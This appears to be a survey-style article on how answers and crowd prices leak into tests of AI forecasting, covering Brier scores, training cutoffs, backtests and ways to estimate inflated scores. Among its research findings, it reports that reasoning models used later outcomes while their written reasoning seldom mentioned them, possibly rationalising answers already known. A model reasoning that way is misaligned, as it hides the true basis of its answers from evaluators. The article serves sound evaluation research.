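# Leakage of crowd prices and later news into tests of AI forecasting ability

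## How AI forecasters are tested and how a test can leak

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems, currently mostly large language models, to estimate the probability of future events, such as a central bank cutting rates in June or a ceasefire holding until the end of the year. Researchers grade these systems much as they grade human forecasters. They collect the probabilities, wait to see what happens, and measure how far the probabilities were from the outcomes. They often compare the result with the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the same event, or with the forecasts of superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments.

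Waiting for events to resolve a question is slow, so much of the published evidence comes from questions whose answers were already public when the model answered them. Researchers must keep those answers from the model, which has proved hard. A model can pick up an answer from its training text, from a web search, or from the fact that someone chose the question. It can also copy a market price, which breaks no rule but makes it hard to tell whether the score measures the model's skill or that of the market's traders.

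### Questions, prices and scores

A forecasting question names an event, a rule for deciding whether it happened, and a resolution date by which the rule gives an answer. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) express the forecaster's task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I(t)), where Z is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and I(t) is the information available before time t, when the forecast is made. This time t is called the as-of date and falls before the resolution date. A forecast is admissible only if it depends on nothing outside I(t).

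A question resolves when its outcome is settled under the rule. Some questions can be resolved by looking up a figure, such as whether the number of protests in Niger recorded in a public conflict database rose by 10% in a month. For others, someone has to judge from the news whether the rule's conditions were met, and then the platform hosting the question declares yes or no.

Many questions also have a crowd forecast. On a prediction market, the forecast comes from the price, so a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens and trades at 85 cents implies a probability of roughly 85%. Metaculus, a forecasting platform without such contracts, combines its users' probabilities into one number. Individuals tend to find both kinds of forecast hard to beat, which is why they are popular benchmarks for AI.

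The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a forecast f and an outcome o it is (f − o)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. If an event's true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast f works out as

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is zero only when f = p, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest belief. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. A commenter under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that the best possible forecaster of coin flips scores 0.25, while the best possible forecaster of whether a twenty-sided die will land on a given face scores 0.0475, even though neither has any predictive insight. Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore cannot be compared directly.

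Brier scores are also hard to interpret because they are based on squared errors. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives 50, perfect foresight gives 100, and being certain and wrong every time gives 0. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 in their example becomes about 70.6. The Index measures distance from the truth, not the percentage of right answers. Someone who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that did not would be on the right side of 50% every time and have an Index of 51.

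The Index is not strictly proper. On a single question it reduces to 100 × (1 − |f − o|), so a forecaster maximizes the expected score by answering 0 or 1, whichever is more likely. Kučinskas and colleagues at first described the Index as strictly proper but withdrew the statement when readers objected. In their worked example, the distortion is already very small with ten independent questions.

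Real questions are often not independent, though, which also matters for the Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who assumes one side will win an even-odds election and answers every question about the following year's politics on that assumption. This strategy does badly on average, but it has an even chance of an excellent score, and so a better chance of topping a leaderboard than honest probabilities would have.

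### Backtests and live tests

In a live test, forecasters submit their probabilities before the outcome exists, so the outcome cannot leak into the test. They are scored once it is known. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard. The drawback is delay, since a question about next year takes a year to score, and by then the model may be out of use.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a live test of this kind. It draws its market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus, and generates its dataset questions by template from public data series such as share prices and economic statistics (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, each fortnightly round has 250 questions of each type.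 The organisers sample the questions ten days ahead and record a crowd price, called the freeze value, for each market question. Teams then have 24 hours to answer. Scoring starts after 14 days, and a system enters the main leaderboard after 50 days, when many market questions are still open. Karger and colleagues score an open question provisionally by the squared difference between the forecast and the previous day's crowd price, so agreement with the crowd counts as accuracy until the question resolves.

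A backtest avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved. The researcher picks an as-of date in the past, restricts the model to information that was public then, and can score the answers the same day. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) describes one such test of a model whose training ended in mid-2023. The researchers limited its news searches by date, which let them use thousands of questions that had closed since then. Developers are reluctant to give up this speed because improving a forecasting system takes many rounds of trial and error, and a year per round is too long.

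Backtesting is difficult because the researcher must simulate ignorance of the answer. The model may already have learned it, and the search engine almost certainly has it somewhere in its index. Backtests also become less reliable over time because, as Karger and colleagues point out, each new generation of models is trained on later text, and a fixed set of questions eventually falls inside the period that text covers.

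### Four channels

Information that distorts a forecasting score can reach the model in four ways.

- Through training. A developer states a training cutoff, the date after which the model is said to have seen no text, but the date is often approximate, and later stages of training can add newer facts.
- Through search. A search engine set to return only old pages may return one that somebody has since updated. It may also rank old pages by what later proved important.
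- Through question selection. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can only grade the answer if the discovery has already happened, so the answer must be yes.
- Through crowd prices. The probability that a market or platform gives for the same question may be in the prompt, in a search result or in the training text.

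The first three channels carry outcome leakage, meaning information from after the as-of date. Xu and colleagues distinguish later information in the model's inputs from outcomes in its training data. This distinction covers search and training well but fits question selection less well, because the choice of questions can give answers away even when no document the model sees contains later information. In all three cases, the forecast depends on something outside I(t), and its score overstates what the system could have done on the as-of date.

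A crowd price from before the as-of date belongs to I(t). A careful human forecaster would look at it, and it would often be a mistake for a system not to use it. This is price exposure, and it changes what the score means. As Paleka and colleagues observe, a finding that a model matches human performance may be circular if the model has access to the crowd's price. A live test doesn't prevent this, because the price is as visible on the day as any other public fact. A price recorded after the as-of date has absorbed later news, so it counts as outcome leakage.

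An invented example shows how the scores diverge. Three systems forecast whether a closed harbour will reopen to container ships by 30 June. The as-of date is 1 May, when the market price is 0.85. The harbour reopens on 12 June, so the outcome is yes.

| What the system used | Forecast | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| News up to 1 May, no price | 0.60 | 0.16 | 60 |
| The same news and the market price, which it follows | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 85 |
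| An article from 13 June | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 99 |

Only the worst of these scores reflects a system's own reading of the news. Even so, a single score of 0.16 is weak evidence, since a program that answered 0.60 to every question would have earned it too. Distinguishing the system from such a program would take a large set of questions.

Anyone could get the score of 0.0225 by submitting the market price unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether the system understands harbours. Suppose the price is well calibrated, so that 85 in 100 such events happen. By the formula above, the expected score per question is 0.1275 for following the price and 0.19 for answering 0.60. A system can thus improve its expected score by a third just by learning to defer to the market. Knowing when to defer is useful, but it is a different ability from forecasting unaided.

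The third system's score of 0.0001 measures reading comprehension. It would have scored the same if the harbour had stayed shut, because a later article would have reported that and the system would have answered 0.01. The system that followed the price would have scored 0.7225 in that case. Leaked answers therefore lower an average score sharply, and a few of them can decide a close comparison.

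### The claims of 2024

Several papers in 2024 relied on close comparisons of this sort to place language models near, level with or above human crowds. That September, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* examined four of them. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting systems, disclosed that cheap superhuman forecasters would have made much of its own work obsolete. It proposed that a "superhuman" forecaster should consistently beat the crowd forecast on many randomly selected questions from a good platform. One commenter thought this standard unfairly high because the crowd outperforms nearly every individual in it. FutureSearch replied that the comparison with the crowd came from the papers themselves.

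FutureSearch judged *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, to be the most careful of the four. This was the backtest that Astral Codex Ten described. The system retrieved news articles, reasoned over them and averaged several forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. FutureSearch objected mainly to describing this as approaching human level, because the paper elsewhere treats a difference of 0.02 as large. Paleka and colleagues later found that at least 3.8% of the questions had distant deadlines and were in the set only because the event had happened early. A forecaster that knows it is in a backtest could infer the answers to those questions. Any such help would have improved the system's score, so the real gap with the crowd was, if anything, wider than 0.03.

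Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported that the median of twelve models' forecasts on 31 questions rivalled a human crowd. They counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. FutureSearch objected to this definition rather than to leakage, pointing out that it would also make the study's human crowd, which scored 0.19, equivalent to someone who always answered 50%, which scores 0.25. Elvis Hsieh's group compared Manifold market prices from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts made on a later, unspecified date, and relied on Google's date filter to keep out the news in between.

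In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced a bot named FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. The bot was built from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, a news search and an elaborate prompt. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, they reported 87.7% accuracy, plus or minus 1.4, against 87.0% for the crowd. To guard against leakage, they relied on GPT-4o's training data ending in October 2023 and on the search returning only articles from before a set date.

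Readers tested both safeguards almost immediately. One of the announcement's example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In the thread under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a commenter searched Google for that topic, limiting results to before October 2023. On the commenter's first try, the top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024. After looking further into the bot's code, the same commenter reported that it did check web pages' tags for a last-updated date, though such tags may not be reliable. The example therefore shows that the date filter let later news through, but not how much of that news reached the bot.

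Halawi challenged the other safeguard, GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023. The model could report that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened in late October 2023 and was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset. Because the event fell so close to the cutoff, this is weak evidence that the stated date was false. It is better evidence that a cutoff given only as a month is too imprecise for choosing test questions. Halawi then ran the bot's published code on 324 questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. That gap of 0.054 is about as large as the gap between the bot and a forecaster who always answers 50%. The rerun was informal and posted on social media, and at least one commenter wanted someone else to repeat it before relying on it.

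The original result was fragile in any case. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a review from Metaculus, reports that the bot's raw forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The bot moved ahead, at 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, which passes each probability through a fitted curve to improve calibration. The crowd's forecasts were not scaled. The bot's lead of 0.0018 over 177 questions is so small that four leaked questions would be enough to produce it, if leaked answers score close to zero and the leaked questions are otherwise typical.

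From the start, Phan and colleagues used "superhuman" to mean roughly as accurate as a crowd, and they listed weaknesses, including poor forecasts on very recent events. The Metaculus review still places their result among several claims of parity based on backtests, none of which it accepts as conclusive.

FutureSearch estimated in 2024 that the best bots could beat average and even experienced human forecasters but were very unlikely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of forecasters on Metaculus. Live tests at the time fit that estimate. Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with a team of its top human forecasters, the Pros, on questions that are still open, and a score of zero means a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score as −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, when Phan and colleagues made their announcement, and −20.03 in the second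 quarter of 2025. The Pros are a different opponent from the Metaculus crowd, so these scores do not refute the announcement directly, as Halawi's rerun would if it holds, but they make it hard to believe that an elaborate prompt and a news search had brought GPT-4o to the level of the best human forecasting.

The bots have since mostly caught up. Their score against the Pros rose from −1.25 in spring 2026 to −0.26 that summer, when the difference between the two teams was no longer statistically significant. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar convergence on that benchmark.

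## Outcomes a model learned in training

A language model can learn how a question turned out without ever seeing the question. In the harbour example, the as-of date is 1 May and the harbour reopens on 12 June. If a model's training text runs to September, it probably includes June's shipping news, the port operator's half-year results and an August story about a ship that docked there, even if it includes no forecasting question about the harbour. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to predict such text better. The model can then draw on the reopening when someone asks for a forecast as of 1 May, and deleting the benchmark's questions from the training data would not prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports an experiment in which forecasts improved steadily as researchers planted more documents stating the outcome, up to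 64 per question. A model can also learn old crowd forecasts from its training text.

Current models learn a great deal about outcomes in training. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. From a description of a trial's design, with no title or registry number, the models produced the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the 675 trials. Fezzi scored the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen completed trial as more likely to finish than a randomly chosen stopped one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the registry number and title, the models scored within 0.016 AUC of their results when given the design description.

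### Stated cutoffs and release dates

Using only questions that resolved after a model's training cutoff may not exclude every outcome the model learned in training, because developers do not choose that date with forecasting tests in mind. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish it to tell users when the model's answers become unreliable. The date may describe only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from general text. Later stages, in which developers adjust the model using people's preferences between answers, can add newer facts. Some developers, including Mistral, have published no date.

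Paleka and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The August 2024 version states a cutoff of October 2023 and normally denies knowing of anything later. Asked for the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it knew of no such meeting. The researchers then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, to say that its cutoff was November 2023. The model now correctly answered 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. They cannot confirm a leak, because press reports in October were already discussing a visit and the model could have guessed the most likely date.

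Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey, *LLMLagBench*, to find when models' knowledge actually ends. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and located the dates at which accuracy dropped.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
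| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Knowledge that thins out early, as in gpt-oss-120b, does not harm a backtest. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the worrying case because it had some knowledge of events up to seven months after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o's knowledge dropped off on 29 October 2023, which fits Halawi's observation that the model knew who had become speaker of the House late that month.

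A measured drop in accuracy does not rule out knowledge of later events. Pęzik and colleagues estimate the earliest probable cutoff, but a backtest needs the latest possible one, and a model may still know scattered facts from after the point where its average accuracy falls. Refusals can also hide knowledge. GPT-4o, for example, declined 99% of the questions after its drop. Coverage also varies by subject. Fezzi notes that, according to Google's documentation, Gemini 3.6 Flash has a cutoff of March 2026, but its knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025.

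A model whose weights stay fixed cannot have learned in training any outcome that became known after its release. Its system prompt can still supply news that was not in the training data. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app, for example, reportedly gave a model with a cutoff of November 2024 the news that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025. A provider can also serve a different model under the same name. Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google's service and received answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash. A tester therefore has to record which version answered and control the instructions it received.

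Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff if too few questions resolve after the release date. The buffer protects against a loosely stated cutoff and a little newer material from later training, but its length is a judgement about how far the training data is likely to run past the cutoff, so it guarantees nothing. It also has less advantage over waiting for the release date than it used to, because cutoffs have moved closer to release dates. GPT-5.5 has a stated cutoff of 1 December 2025, and the version Fezzi tested dates from 23 April 2026, so a five-month buffer would end after that version's date. A later start date also leaves fewer questions. Fezzi found 136 suitable trials whose status became final from December 2025 on, but only 43 from July 2026 on, and only nine of those 43 had stopped early.

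### Telling a model to forget

Some researchers have tried to make the older questions usable by instructing the model to answer as if it knew nothing after the as-of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and questions from Metaculus tournaments. The paper gives the number of questions as both 470 and 477, but its breakdown adds up to 477, with 201 that resolved before the earliest of the nine models' cutoffs and 276 that resolved after the latest. Any of the models could have learned the answers to the first set in training, but none could have learned the answers to the second. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that obeyed should do about equally well on both.

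The models did much better on the older set. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because so much of the training text covers them. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, with the explanation that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession.

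Most leaks were less visible than that. Li and colleagues also had the models reason step by step before answering, which made little difference once the instruction was in place. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. Their remaining gap was larger than that of the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064 with direct answers and 0.097 against 0.067 with step-by-step reasoning. Yet their written reasoning was slightly less likely to mention later events, with no mention in 98.8% of cases, against 98.2% for the others. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check whether it used the answer.

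Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches a model to build a plausible argument for an answer it already has. They did not test this, and a simpler explanation is that these models recall more. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) cites evidence that stronger recall of later events often goes with more leakage.

Human forecasters found the newer questions only slightly harder. In the first two weeks after a question opened, the Metaculus community's Brier score was 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. But a model that really knew nothing after 2022 would be forecasting less than a year and a half ahead on the older questions and more than two years ahead on the newer ones. It should do somewhat worse on the newer set even if it obeyed its instructions perfectly, so the 52% probably includes some real difference in difficulty.

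Comparing models on identical questions avoids this problem. Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but largely before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which the paper gives as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at 0.21 to 0.23. DeepSeek also had a few more months of background knowledge, which may explain part of its advantage, but the reversal is hard to explain without leaked outcomes. It is stronger evidence that the instruction fails than the 52% figure is of how badly it fails.

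An earlier paper, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that models followed such instructions 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about the fact they were supposed to forget, but 19.2% of the time when an event after the simulated cutoff affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that moved them to 2021 had not yet happened. Reasoning models did far better than others on these indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 complying 72% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15%.

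The models had different tasks in the two studies, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding. Gao and colleagues offered two answers, one for each state of knowledge, and counted a success when the model switched. A model can do this by working out what people in 2018 would have expected and picking that option. It may be harder to give a probability without letting the real outcome influence it.

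Better prompt wording reduces this leakage. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions where a later event affects the answer but isn't itself asked about, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, whereas ordinary step-by-step reasoning cut it to 25.1%. On simpler questions about whether a historical event had happened yet, the best prompt raised Llama 3.3's success rate from 72% to about 90%. That would still be too much leakage for a backtest, because if one question in ten leaks, a system that would have a Brier score of 0.20 without leakage could get about 0.18, which is enough to decide a close comparison.

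Researchers have also begun to change the model's weights instead of the prompt. *TEMPO* (2026) describes fine-tuning (further training) that teaches a model to ignore what it knows about events after a given date. Standard unlearning methods are poorly suited to this because they are designed to erase facts permanently, while a backtest needs the model to ignore different facts for each as-of date.

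### Testing for memory directly

Even if instructions cannot remove an outcome from a model, a tester can try to find out whether the model knows it. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the US economy had grown at an annual rate above 2%. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, but models whose training text ended too early to include most of the answers scored as high as 0.64, apparently because their general assumptions about different eras happened to match events. A score of 0.60 on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model remembers the outcomes.

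Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them clearly beat a control that answered each question with a model trained only on earlier text. They seem to have memorized which years were strong, though the data cannot show whether they have memorized individual quarters. Arunkumar and colleagues then used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to estimate current growth, and detected no gain from memory. Their test could detect only improvements of roughly 9% or more, so smaller gains are still possible.

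Scores meant to show whether a model saw a particular document in training mostly sorted the Federal Reserve's documents by era and type. Searching the training text worked better where possible. The last matching Federal Reserve document in the pretraining text of OLMo-2, an open model, dated from November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff.

Comparing each model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff is a cruder check, but it applies directly to forecasting questions. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models, without web search, on questions from the play-money market Manifold. For 11 of the models, some questions fell inside the training period, and all 11 were more accurate on those questions than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Douven also compared the average forecast of ten large commercial models with that of five small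 models that run on a local machine. The small models' Brier score was 35.8% worse on the 208 questions of the main set, but only 8.9% worse on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff.

The change came mostly from the commercial models, whose raw scores worsened from 0.254 on the main set to 0.312 on the clean one. The small models scored 0.345 and 0.340, and nearly all of their questions fell after their training cutoffs even in the main set. This pattern is better explained by the loss of answers learned in training than by harder questions, although staler background knowledge may also have hurt the commercial models. Both groups did worse on the clean questions than a constant forecast of 50%, so they showed too little skill for the comparison to establish that model size hardly matters for forecasting.

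The ranking of individual models also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.532 between the two sets. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this change is surely due to chance, and Douven considers 94 questions too few for a stable ranking.

Fezzi's cancer trials suggest that memory does not explain every difference between models. GPT-5.5's AUC was 0.844 on the older trials and 0.647 on trials that became final after its cutoff. Memory would produce a drop of that size, although the two sets differ in more than date, since the older one includes only trials with posted results. But memory did not explain why Claude Opus 5.5 outscored GPT-5.5. If it had, Claude's lead should have been larger on trials that only Claude could have seen, yet it was 0.01 on those and 0.24 on trials that neither model could have seen. The 0.24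 figure is very uncertain because that group has only nine stopped trials.

### Models trained only on older text

The surest way to keep an outcome out of a model's weights is to train the model from scratch only on text written up to the as-of date. Developers of such models collect text with reliable dates, discard everything later than a chosen day, and repeat the training run for each new date. Later training stages need the same care, because the example conversations that turn a text predictor into an assistant can reintroduce later facts. The twelve models in *DatedGPT* (2026), with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, learned to follow instructions from examples based on each year's documents. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, restricted the answers of a model of the world before 1913 to vocabulary found in the historical sources.

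These models are less capable than ordinary ones, mainly because they are small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), in its survey of the field, describes an early series that was only as large as the smallest version of GPT-2. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters, or individual weights, and compete with open models of similar size. Kelly (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, reached 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of dated text. The results approach those of ordinary models of comparable size, though a gap remains on several tasks, so the handicap at equal size looks modest.

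The gap between date-limited models and current frontier models is very large. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the 13-billion-parameter Talkie-1930 scored 20.3 on knowledge questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model without a historical date limit, scored only 25.5, so most of the gap probably comes from scale rather than the date limit. Text from early periods is also scarce. Luo and colleagues assembled 54 billion tokens from before 1913, about a twentieth of what Kelly used.

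A yearly cutoff also excludes some legitimate information. In their control, Arunkumar and colleagues gave a document from December to a model whose training text had ended the previous December. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, acknowledge that date limits reduce performance and propose their models as a conservative benchmark for measuring leakage in others. This use is more convincing than backtesting, because a clean backtest of a model with a few billion parameters does not show how well a frontier model forecasts.

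### Training on past forecasting questions

Leakage can also arise when developers train a model specifically to forecast. Typically, the model answers a question that has already resolved, and the training program scores its probability against the outcome and uses the score as a reward to adjust the weights. Each adjustment also gives the model some information about what happened. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model that trains on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries. Once it has learned who won the election, it can infer that the same candidate won their party's primary. The reward for the second question then reinforces recall instead of forecasting, and if the validation questions come from the same months, that recall can be mistaken for forecasting skill.

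Training on the same questions more than once makes this worse, because by the second pass the model has already learned the outcomes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, therefore went through their training questions only once, in date order. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, and later on 100,000 more that a program had generated. For the final test, they used only questions whose forecast dates fell after the last training question had resolved. The best version scored 0.190 on 1,265 such questions (lower is better), ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 0.202 but well behind Polymarket's own prices at 0.151.

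In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), the author regrets not separating training and validation questions by date, but reports that this has not affected results in practice. This is one developer's experience, not a measurement, and the effect presumably depends on how closely the questions are related.

Each question has two dates, when it was asked and when its outcome became known, and training in chronological order has to account for both. Suppose a model trains on a question from January about an election in June, and then on a question from March about a candidate's poll numbers in April. The questions are in the order in which people asked them, but if the program rewards the first answer at once, the model learns from June's result before it makes its March forecast. The program has to delay each reward until the sequence reaches the date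 when the outcome became known.

Training on questions in the correct date order solves only part of the problem. Suppose a model's pretraining ends in December and it is then trained on questions from January to June. By June it has learned the outcomes from January to May, so it is being trained to forecast from the end of May rather than from December. Paleka and colleagues conclude that sorting by date teaches a model to predict over short horizons. They would prefer a method that penalises memorising particular events, but they do not propose one.

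## Estimating how much memorised outcomes raise a backtest score

Researchers usually look for memorised outcomes as Douven did, by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses a drop in scores after the cutoff to argue that part of a model's apparent skill may be memory. But the size of the drop can't be taken as the size of the leak, because models' scores also drop on questions whose answers they cannot have memorised.

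### The usual check on clean questions

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie applied the check to five flagship models in a setting where it should have shown no effect. They started with 1,646 resolved market questions from ForecastBench's archive and kept, for each model, only those that resolved at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff. They split these at the median resolution date and compared the two halves as if the cutoff fell between them. They measured the crowd price's squared error minus the model's, which partly adjusts for question difficulty.

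Four of the five models (GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6) did significantly better against the crowd on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that these four had memorised the outcomes, which did not yet exist when their training data ended.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, since a model's knowledge is fresher for a question that resolves two months after its cutoff than for one that resolves a year after. MiniMax-M3, the one model that passed, had the latest cutoff, so its usable questions covered the shortest period, March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, none significant. The intervals still reach 0.04 to 0.06, so some gap may remain. But GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008 with no change in the model,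 which suggests that the check mostly measured the length of the period the questions covered.

A change in the mix of questions can also distort the comparison in either direction. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no search. Claude Opus 4.1, which has an estimated cutoff of March 2025, scored 0.211 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and a better 0.183 on questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 on, whose outcomes it could not have memorised. Two older Qwen models, for which Li, Li and Cong count both sets as unseen, improved by similar amounts, 0.030 and 0.021. Always answering with the base rate would also score 0.018 better on the later questions, because their outcomes were more lopsided. A shift of that size could easily mask a 0.02 gain from leakage on the older questions.

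### Skill, recency and leakage

Suppose the harbour in the earlier example closed in March. A model whose training text ends in April was trained on reports of the closure and the repairs. A model whose text ends the previous December was not, so its forecast on 1 May will probably be worse. The first model's advantage comes from recency and is legitimate, because the news was public on the as-of date. The score should keep that advantage, along with any skill in inferring from the repair reports that the harbour should reopen in time. The correction should subtract only leakage, which is the gain from training on later text that reports the reopening.

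In symbols, let g be the number of days from a model's cutoff to a question's resolution, so that g is negative for outcomes the model may have seen, and let x stand for the question's difficulty. The backtest shows the model's average Brier score, m(x, g). Write m₀(x, g) for the honest score, which the same model would have earned from legitimate information alone, and L(x, g) for the amount by which leakage lowers it:

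m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g).

m₀ includes both skill and recency. L is zero after the cutoff and, by assumption, never negative before it. The inflation, B, is the average of L over the questions that resolved before the cutoff.

A backtest's forecasts and outcomes are enough to calculate m but not to divide it into m₀ and L. If a model scores 0.15 before its cutoff, its score without the leak may also be 0.15, or it may be 0.25, with the leak lowering it by 0.10. Both explanations fit the same forecasts and outcomes, so no statistical test on that data can tell them apart. Zhang and Stadie prove that every value of B from 0 to the average of 1 − m, here 0.85, is consistent with the data. A larger backtest measures m more precisely but does not narrow this range.

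The top of that range is far-fetched, since it requires an honest model that is certain and wrong every time. Assuming that the honest model does no worse than answering 50% to everything would cut the range to between 0 and 0.10, which is still wide compared with the differences of 0.02 or less that have decided published comparisons. The assumption isn't safe either, because the commercial models Douven tested did worse than answering 50% on questions from after their cutoffs.

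The theorem also means that a model whose scores stay level across its cutoff may still have memorised outcomes. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from outside forecasting, using 1,643 questions that a language model wrote from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on papers from after their cutoffs, so the usual check would not have detected memorisation. But three of these models did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse after the cutoff when they filled in blanks in abstracts from the same collection. Three models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on abstracts from an earlier benchmark. These drops are small, but the models had been trained on the same papers whichever way the questions were written. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a nearly level result for GPT-4.1 and sensibly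 does not treat it as a limit on contamination, since the earlier and later groups also differ in how many papers they contain.

### What partial recall is worth

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie treat partial recall as a pull towards the truth. If P₀ is the honest forecast, Y the outcome (1 or 0) and w the strength of the pull, from 0 for no recall to 1 for full recall, the model's forecast is

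P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(P₀ − Y), so recall shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w. With b₀ = (P₀ − Y)² as the honest Brier score, the model actually scores (1 − w)²b₀, and it saves

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w).

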